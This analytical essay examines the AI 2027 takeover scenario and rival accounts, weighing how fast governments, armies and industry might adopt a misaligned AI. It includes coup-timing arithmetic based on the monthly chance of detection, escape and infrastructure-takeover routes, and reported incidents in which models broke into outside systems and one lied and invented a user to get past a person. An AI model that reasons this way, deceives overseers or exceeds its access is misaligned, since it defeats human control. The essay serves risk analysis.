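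Agent-5 loses very little by waiting, so it prefers reliability to speed. But waiting makes sense only if people are unlikely to catch it. Suppose a coup has a 60% chance of success in December 2027 and a 95% chance in mid-2030. Waiting those 30 months is better for Agent-5 if people have less than about a 1.5% chance of catching it each month. At 3% a month, its chance of going undetected for the whole period would be only 40%, so it would do better to attempt the coup immediately. Good monitoring could therefore lead an AI like this to act early, while people still had a fair chance of stopping it.

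The AI Futures Project also writes that December was "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. By this account, people lose control about six months before the public release, and before the zones open and most of the military use takes place.

This seems to conflict with people still running Agent-5's power supply in 2028. Both can be true if people can still physically switch it off but no longer have any realistic chance of deciding to. To make that decision, officials would have to notice the danger and agree about it while relying on Agent-5 for advice.

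The remark about December is written with hindsight, from a future in which governments went on to give the AI weapons and factories, so it doesn't prove that access for a few officials is enough for a takeover. If Congress had banned giving it either in January 2028, people might have kept control for longer.

In December, Agent-5 also influences people who don't use it directly. Many people in government, the media, the armed forces and business can already choose from software and smaller AIs that Agent-5 has designed. The AI Futures Project compares this to the dot-com boom compressed into a month, but with products that work. A newspaper could depend on one of these products without any of its staff talking to Agent-5.

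### What the later steps add

The later steps remove the remaining ways to stop the AI. Robots replace the workers who could have gone on strike, the AI gets its own army, and Consensus-1 replaces the rival that could have exposed it. The robots also let the AI kill people without cutting off its own power supply.

### Would the story work without public release?

OpenBrain releases a powerful model to the public twice during the relevant period. In July 2027, its American rivals release AIs almost as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini. Investors put billions into start-ups, companies almost stop hiring new programmers, and one in ten Americans considers an AI a close friend.

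Releasing Agent-3-mini earns OpenBrain little goodwill. Only 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove, and its rating falls further in August. OpenBrain also doesn't need Agent-3-mini to build Agent-4.

Agent-5 benefits more from its release in mid-2028. OpenBrain first demonstrates, correctly, that the model will always refuse malicious requests, but this doesn't show what Agent-5 might do for its own reasons. Agent-5 helps the government manage the job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced. Even people who distrust it often become less suspicious after long conversations with it.

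That goodwill could matter because the United States elects a president in November 2028. The Race ending doesn't describe the election, but the Slowdown ending does. In March, AI is voters' top concern, and most want it to stop. In May, OpenBrain releases a small version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI. The Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, leads by five points in September, though the treaty with China also helps him.

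In the Race ending, a president elected on a promise to stop AI would take office in January 2029, before the treaty had replaced the two countries' AIs. Public release would make the election of such a president less likely, but Agent-5 could also protect itself by helping friendly politicians win, which wouldn't require the public to use it.

Releasing weaker models might be more important than releasing Agent-5, because revenue from them helps pay for the chips. The AI Futures Project imagines that AI companies' revenue triples in 2025, that OpenBrain becomes worth $1 trillion, and that annual spending on datacentres doubles to $400 billion. Without customers for its early products, OpenBrain would need another source of money, such as the government, to train Agent-4 so soon.

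### Would it work without armies and factories?

If officials took advice from Agent-5, but a law kept it out of weapons and blocked the special economic zones, it could still have a great deal of influence over policy. But it would need human workers to survive, so the killing of humans that AI 2027 sets in 2030 would have to wait.

A ban on military and industrial use might not last, because Agent-5 would have strong reason to get it repealed and the legislators who could repeal it would be talking to Agent-5 for hours a day. Repeal would be much less likely if lawmakers got their advice about the ban from other sources.

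Access to factories matters more to the AI's takeover than access to the army. If commanders refused to use AI but governments allowed robot factories for civilian goods, the AI would still gain a workforce and could later use the factories to make drones. It also wouldn't need to win a battle if it had biological weapons.

If the AI instead got control of the armed forces but no robot factories, it might be able to force people to keep working. This would be a takeover by Christiano's definition, but it would leave people alive. The AI's position would also be less secure than in the Race ending, because millions of workers could sabotage the power supply.

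### Would it work without access for officials?

OpenBrain could keep Agent-5 in-house and still let its advice reach the government. For example, the chief executive could ask Agent-5 to write a briefing on special economic zones and give the President a printed copy. The President would be reading Agent-5's advice, but OpenBrain could truthfully say that no one outside the company had used the model.

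The zones could still open if officials liked the proposals, but Agent-5 would find it harder to learn what every official wanted. Human lobbyists would have to make the case in person. This would probably take longer and give more people a chance to notice that something was wrong.

The AI could also leave the company and find support abroad, as American officials in the scenario fear. The AI Futures Project compares this to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and returned to destroy it with an army made up mostly of the Aztecs' local enemies. A foreign government that sheltered the AI would still be using it outside the lab, but American officials wouldn't control that decision.

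### Would it work without internal use?

If OpenBrain stopped using Agent-4 for its own work in October 2027, Agent-4 couldn't build Agent-5, and officials, commanders and investors would have no Agent-5 to trust in 2028. Every later step on the American side therefore depends on this internal use.

But a rule for one company wouldn't stop the others. DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, and China could give it the same powers. OpenBrain would also have to guard its existing models. In January 2027, its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped.

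Restrictions on external deployment would come too late to prevent the creation of Agent-5, but they could still slow or prevent its later gains. They would probably help most if they kept AI from running weapons and robot factories, because public release contributes little to the takeover.

### Takeovers that rely less on trust

Other writers imagine AIs that take power without governments giving it to them. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes an AI called U3 that automates research inside its company while pretending to cooperate. People worry about its alignment, but commercial and international competition leads them to ignore the warnings. U3 becomes superintelligent and secretly takes control of its developers' infrastructure.

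This resembles AI 2027 up to November 2027, but U3 then gains power through control that its developers don't know it has. It therefore doesn't need them to agree to give it more authority.

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, relies even less on willing adoption. Its fictional AI, Sable, copies itself out of its company, then finds money and human helpers online. It spreads a disease, and people rely on AI more as they look for treatments and replacements for sick workers. They need AI because of the disaster, whereas people in AI 2027 adopt it because life seems to be going well.

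Ajeya Cotra's account is closer to AI 2027. In a passage Steckler quotes, she describes a rogue group of AI agents that gradually gains full control of an AI company and the development of its future models. By then, she writes, governments and militaries may fully depend on those models, which would let the agents seize hard power. Like Agent-5, her agents are first used inside the company but need outside institutions to gain that power.

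### What Christiano said about the route

Christiano described a route that relies more on escape. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Christiano imagines a group of agents gaining effective control of the AI company that runs them and copying themselves out of it. Billions of superhumanly capable copies take over internet-dependent infrastructure, then overthrow the American government.

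In this version, an AI could gain power over the government by controlling its computers, without anyone choosing to adopt or trust the AI. The government already uses the internet, as do the banks, hospitals and electricity companies that people rely on, so the AI could gain power over them in the same way.

The AI also does not have to win over most of the public. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on another of the Toronto lectures, in which Christiano said an AI could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. An official who wanted to cut the power to a datacentre might then face protests from people who thought they were resisting a coup.

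He also doubts that an AI needs much practice outside the lab. In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that people might be unable to compete with or control even a system trained entirely inside a datacentre. Experience plays a small role in the AI Futures Project's scenario. In mid-2028 Agent-5 has only a few months of practice in most professions, and some people are briefly still better at niche skills. Agent-5 makes up for this by learning faster than any human and by having read every book on every subject.

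Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers pressed ahead without taking precautions that would slow them down. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

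His main proposal also concerns what happens inside companies. According to Constantin, he wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got enough access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of their algorithmic work. If a company slowed down for safety, a thief could keep going with its methods. He thinks fixing security would take at least several months and possibly a year.

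An AI that escapes loses the chips and growing trust that give Agent-4 and Agent-5 a reason to stay. Christiano's route makes more sense for an AI that expects its developers to catch or replace it, or that can spread too fast for them to respond.

His route also leaves open how the AI would keep running without people. The AI could meet Christiano's definition of a takeover years before it could kill humanity without endangering itself, as Consensus-1 does in 2030.

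### Real models that reached outside systems

Real models have already entered systems that nobody meant them to reach. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 got malicious software onto 15 outside systems and then entered a security company's database.

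The models didn't need customers or officials to adopt them first. A single copy worked in each run, for about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed a related problem on 21 July, in which several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment.

It is less clear what the models thought they were doing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this as the explanation, but later concluded that the model had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model stopped its attack once it realised its target was real, but carried on in most replays.

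These incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. For the tests, it had removed the usual safeguards against hacking, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But when it recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

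All four incidents were much less extreme than Agent-5's behaviour. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked with other copies or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents support the claim that an AI can get into outside systems without permission, but they don't show that it would use that access to seek power.

A separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute came closer to the part of Christiano's account that involves people. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, but the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. Christiano used the case as an example in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that a person stood in the way of the model's task, so it lied to him and invented a second user to support its request. It also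 tried to hide what it had done.

Inventing a supporter to get past one person is much easier than raising an army. Steckler takes incidents like these seriously but doubts that they are early steps towards an AI overthrowing governments by force. Even an AI that could break into any computer would need people or robots to do its physical work. It might hire people, deceive them or take over automated factories, but in 2026 there weren't nearly enough robots to replace human workers.

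## How fast are the steps outside the company, and is that pace credible?

Agent-5 starts work inside OpenBrain in November 2027, and by mid-2030 almost everyone is dead. In those 31 months, two governments, their armed forces and much of industry adopt and come to depend on a new technology. The AI Futures Project has published much less about how fast they could do that than about how fast a company could build the AI.

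### How long each step takes

The table gives the approximate length of each step in the Race ending, counted from the step before.

| Step | Reached in | Time taken | Basis the AI Futures Project gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the committee's vote to Agent-5's internal deployment | November 2027 | 1 month | The takeoff supplement, which forecasts how fast AI improves once it does its own research |
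| To access for senior officials | December 2027 | 1 month | No forecast. Agent-5 is very useful, and officials who refuse it fall behind |
| To military and public deployment | Mid-2028 | 6 months | No forecast. Commanders fear Chinese weapons, and tests show that the model refuses malicious requests |
| To a million robots a month | End of 2028 | 6 months | A guess that factories convert five times faster than in the Second World War |
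| To the takeover | Mid-2030 | 18 months | The AI cares more about certain success than about speed |

The AI Futures Project's *Research* page lists five supplements to the scenario, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the AI's goals. None of them covers how quickly governments, armies or industry adopt AI, although an appendix discusses robots.

The project had other grounds for its guesses, including its tabletop exercises and comments from dozens of experts on AI and its governance. Such exercises can show what people decide under pressure, but they are a poor guide to how long a procurement office takes to carry out a decision.

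The 18-month wait before the takeover is the least considered figure in the table. When Daniel Filan of AXRP asked why such a capable AI would wait so long, Lifland said the team didn't feel strongly about the number and hadn't thought much about the exact timing. He noticed that the wait requires an odd combination of beliefs, with the AI almost certain that humans won't take back control but still unsure that it has enough robots.

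This wait is weak evidence of how fast people adopt AI, because the AI would probably wait longer if the robots took longer to build. The pace of adoption matters most between December 2027 and the end of 2028, when officials, commanders and investors give Agent-5 most of its power.

### Why adoption could be fast

New technology usually spreads slowly because people have to rearrange their work around it. A hospital that buys new software has to connect it to patients' records, train its doctors and write new procedures. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written in mid-2025, argues that AI avoids much of this because it is so general and so much like a human assistant. A politician can consult it as he would a member of staff.

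AI can also do much of the remaining work itself. In the scenario, it writes the software, handles the paperwork and tells each factory worker which part to fit. But this only speeds up the work that AI can do. Suppose a government department needs 24 months to adopt a new system: ten for software and paperwork, eight for testing and approval, and six for installing equipment and training staff. If AI did the software and paperwork 100 times faster, those ten months would shrink to about three days, but the department would still need 14 months. To finish in six months, it would also have to cut the other stages by more than half.

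AI 2027 attributes the fast pace outside the company to competition and waived rules. Officials use Agent-5 because their opponents do, and commanders accept it because China has something similar. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects the arms race to push the US and China towards full automation over the public's objections, with most of the economy automated by about 2029. In the special economic zones, governments waive the approvals that would normally delay a factory.

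In a summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project says that rolling the AI out widely is easy because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways".

Once officials trust the AI, it can help remove the rules that slow its adoption, which the AI Futures Project calls a possible feedback loop. But the loop doesn't account for how officials come to trust the AI, which takes only a month in the story. Lifland himself told AXRP that the government would probably be "a bit of a later adopter", though he thinks people near the top of the executive branch might move sooner.

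### Where the scenario is slow

AI 2027 includes several examples of slow adoption. In mid-2025, AI agents don't attract many users, and most people won't let them buy things without approval. In late 2026, bureaucracy and procurement delay the Defense Department's first work with OpenBrain.

In October 2027, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, but the wider economy has changed much less. The AI Futures Project imagines that AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. AI has also created new jobs, though, and unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year.

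The Defense Department adopts AI much faster in 2028 than it did in 2026. The scenario gives some reasons: the AI is far better, the department already has a contract with OpenBrain, and commanders fear China. Those reasons could plausibly shorten a negotiation or persuade a general to sign. They don't explain as well how the department could test a new command system, install it at hundreds of bases and train people to use it in about six months. In 2026, the real Pentagon allowed itself up to six months just to remove Anthropic's models.

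Medicine is the other slow case. In mid-2028 new drugs arrive every week, but they move through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drugs regulator, at a speed the AI Futures Project calls "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow)". By late 2029 most diseases have cures.

Those two statements are hard to reconcile. If a cancer trial follows patients for two years to see whether tumours return, a drug that enters the trial in mid-2028 won't have results until mid-2030. To approve cures by late 2029, the FDA would have to accept shorter trials or trust the AI to predict the results.

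### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known argument for slow adoption in April 2025, the same month as AI 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product that does a particular job, and getting people to use the product. Each step moves at its own speed. A company might invent a better model in a month, but a hospital would still need years to test a diagnostic tool built on it and change how doctors work.

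They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier research they listed about 50 uses of algorithms that predict people's behaviour, including criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models are harder to test because nobody can anticipate every situation in which they will be used, and regulators often require caution.

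One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Safety can also slow the development of a product. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each improvement needed experience on real roads, where companies couldn't put thousands of unsafe cars.

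By this reasoning, weapons should be among the slowest uses. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI research speeds up without limit, so the arrival of Agent-5 wouldn't by itself refute it. Their dispute with the AI Futures Project is partly about whether one kind of delay causes another. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander separates obstacles to AI progress, such as a shortage of chips, from obstacles to automating the economy, such as regulations and the time needed to build factories. If AI can improve itself inside a datacentre, slow factory construction doesn't hold it back at first, so it can become superintelligent and then start work on the factories.

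*The future of AI*, a study by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sets out five scenarios that range from a collapse in AI investment to an intelligence explosion. In a slow one, fitting AI into complex business processes takes "years, not months", because companies have to customise it, review its security and train their staff. But the AI in that scenario also makes basic errors and loses track of long tasks, so the scenario doesn't show that companies would be as slow to adopt a reliable AI.

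### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals still don't have a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but the project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The doctors didn't need their hospitals to buy anything. Alexander, a doctor and blogger, says he and many of his colleagues type in treatment plans and ask whether they have missed something.

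The project gives similar figures for other professions. A 2024 study found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. In separate surveys, 62% of programmers already used AI to help write code, and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

It also points to President Trump's tariffs of April 2025. Several news outlets reported that AI might have determined the rates, because the formula made little sense but matched the output of four popular models. The government denied this without explaining who had done the calculation.

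Narayanan and Kapoor object that figures like these exaggerate how much people rely on AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Only 20% of Americans had adopted personal computers three years after their launch, but a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and the comparison ignores how much people used either. The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance. For example, an official could have got the tariff rates from a chatbot in a single session.

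A fast pace is more credible for some steps than for others. If an official can open a chatbot without permission, Agent-5's advice could reach much of the government very quickly. An air force officer can't put it in control of a squadron of drones as easily, because somebody has to connect it to the aircraft, give it authority to issue orders and accept responsibility for the results. Doctors who ask ChatGPT for a second opinion show how fast AI advice can spread, but they still choose the treatment and sign the prescription.

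The project narrows the disagreement by naming the users who matter most to its scenario: the AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so the argument that adoption will be slow is weakest for them. The project accepts that industry faces more barriers, particularly where AI needs robots and rebuilt factories, but doesn't think they are insurmountable.

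The main evidence from 2025 about the military's pace was the contracts that the Pentagon signed with four AI companies that July, more than a year before the equivalent deal in AI 2027. That counts against the idea that armed forces are always slower than the scenario predicts. But signing a contract is easier than putting an AI in command of troops, so the contracts are weak evidence of how soon that could happen.

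### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that AI will spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do almost everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies built and deployed such an AI within a decade, its effects would not be normal at all.

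This is because strong AGI could do the work that normally slows adoption. When today's AI takes over one task, people move to the next, and the whole process goes only as fast as they do. An AI as adaptable as the best humans could take over the next task too.

The disagreement about adoption is therefore partly about what kind of AI a company can build in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think strong AGI can come out of a laboratory, because it would need long experience of the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think automated research could produce it in a datacentre. If they are right, Agent-5 would already have the abilities that make fast adoption possible by the time OpenBrain first let an official use it.

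Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research is therefore some evidence against their thesis, although AI that helps people do research faster is still well short of AI that can do research without them.

The two sides agree about what kind of AI would be abnormal, but that doesn't settle how fast people would hand it power. An AI could be capable of running an army long before soldiers and lawmakers let it. Both sides think people shouldn't give current AIs autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons and government decisions. If governments followed that advice, even strong AGI would spread slowly in the areas that matter most for a takeover.

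The statement also said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The median forecasts at the time were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. A year later, after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to much earlier dates. AI as Normal Technology, a rival newsletter, has argued that a middle ground between its view and the project's is hard to find, and the shift has probably made it harder.

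### What recent figures add

Consumers can adopt an AI agent quickly. CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* that, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in October 2026, more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half. That is still less than 3% of the two countries' population, and Meta could advertise Muse to its enormous existing user base. Some account holders may never have given the agent anything important to do.

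The figure makes the public release of Agent-5 in mid-2028 look easy, but the takeover barely depends on public use. Muse is better evidence for the public release than for the steps that matter more to the takeover.

A study of programmers shows that AI can increase activity much more than output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release than before.

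This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Software is an easy case because a new app needs no factory and, in most countries, no approval. If faster coding produces so few extra releases, a faster weapons designer might produce few extra weapons.

The AI Futures Project can answer that these programmers used AI as a tool. People still had to decide what to build, check the code and find customers. Agent-5 could do much of that work too. We can therefore learn a lot from the study about adoption before strong AGI, which both sides agree will be gradual, but less about what would happen afterwards.

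The surveys that the AI Futures Project cites are similarly limited, because they mostly measure whether people use AI and how often. To test the scenario, researchers would need to ask government departments which decisions they let AI make without a person's approval, and how long they took to allow this. The surveys also date from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate how many people use AI now.

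On present evidence, the most believable step outside the company is senior officials getting access to Agent-5 within a month, since OpenBrain only has to give a few dozen people an account. It is also plausible that they would come to depend on it over the following months, given how many professionals already consult AI without being told to. Six months is believable for the armed forces to adopt Agent-5 for advice and analysis, but much too short for weapons and command unless commanders skip most of their testing. Converting factories to make robots in the six months after that would require superintelligent management and an unusually good supply of parts.

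### If the outside steps took five times as long

The AI Futures Project thinks AI progress in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower than in its scenario, but it gives no such range for adoption. Suppose Agent-5 still arrives in November 2027, but everything outside the company takes five times as long.

| Event | In AI 2027 | With outside steps five times slower |
|---|---|---|
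| Agent-5 starts work inside OpenBrain | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Senior officials get access | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| The military and the public get it | Mid-2028 | Late 2030 |
| Factories make a million robots a month | End of 2028 | Spring 2033 |
| Takeover | Mid-2030 | Late 2040 |

The takeover comes about ten years later, mostly because the last 18 months are stretched to seven and a half years. That is reasonable if the treaty, the replacement of both countries' chips and the worldwide spread of factories also slow down. If the AI needed only 18 months after reaching a million robots a month, the takeover would come in late 2034.

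The delay would give voters a much bigger say. In AI 2027, Agent-5 is already in the armed forces and the zones are open when Americans elect a president in November 2028. In the slower version, neither has happened by then. A president who won by promising to stop AI could keep it out of the armed forces and the zones without taking anything away from the military. At least two more presidential elections would follow before 2040.

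A slower pace would also give people more time to catch the AI. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that someone finds proof of its disloyalty and acts on it. The chance of catching it between the officials' first access and the takeover would then be 26% in the original story and 78% in the slower one. The monthly chance might fall as people came to trust the AI, or rise as researchers got better at reading its thoughts.

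Slower adoption would also help with defences. Vitalik Buterin's objection that defences should improve as fast as factories and medicine is partly about pace. Somebody would have to install the air filters and disease sensors he describes in millions of buildings, which is the kind of work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take years. The slower version would allow more than a decade for it.

The delay wouldn't change what happens inside OpenBrain. Agent-5 would still be misaligned and become far more intelligent than any human. It would think at 200 times human speed, so the 30 months before the military adopted it would give it 500 years of thinking time, compared with 100 in the original story. It could spend some of that time working out how to persuade officials to move faster. China and America might also slow down by different amounts. If China put AI into its armed forces in one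 year and America took three, American commanders would be under great pressure to catch up.

Slow adoption could also lead the AI to attempt a coup earlier, when it had no robots and people still had a good chance of stopping it. Suppose again that an immediate coup has a 60% chance of success and a later one 95%, and that the AI has a 1% monthly risk of being caught while it waits. If it has to wait 30 months, its overall chance is about 70%, so it does better to wait. If it has to wait 150 months, its chance falls to 21%, so it does better to act at once.

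The AI might also choose a route that needs less permission. Paul Christiano describes one in which copies of the AI take over computer systems that people already use. Slow procurement wouldn't protect a government from an AI that had broken into its networks. But if factories were slow to build robots, the AI would still need human workers for years after it had taken power.
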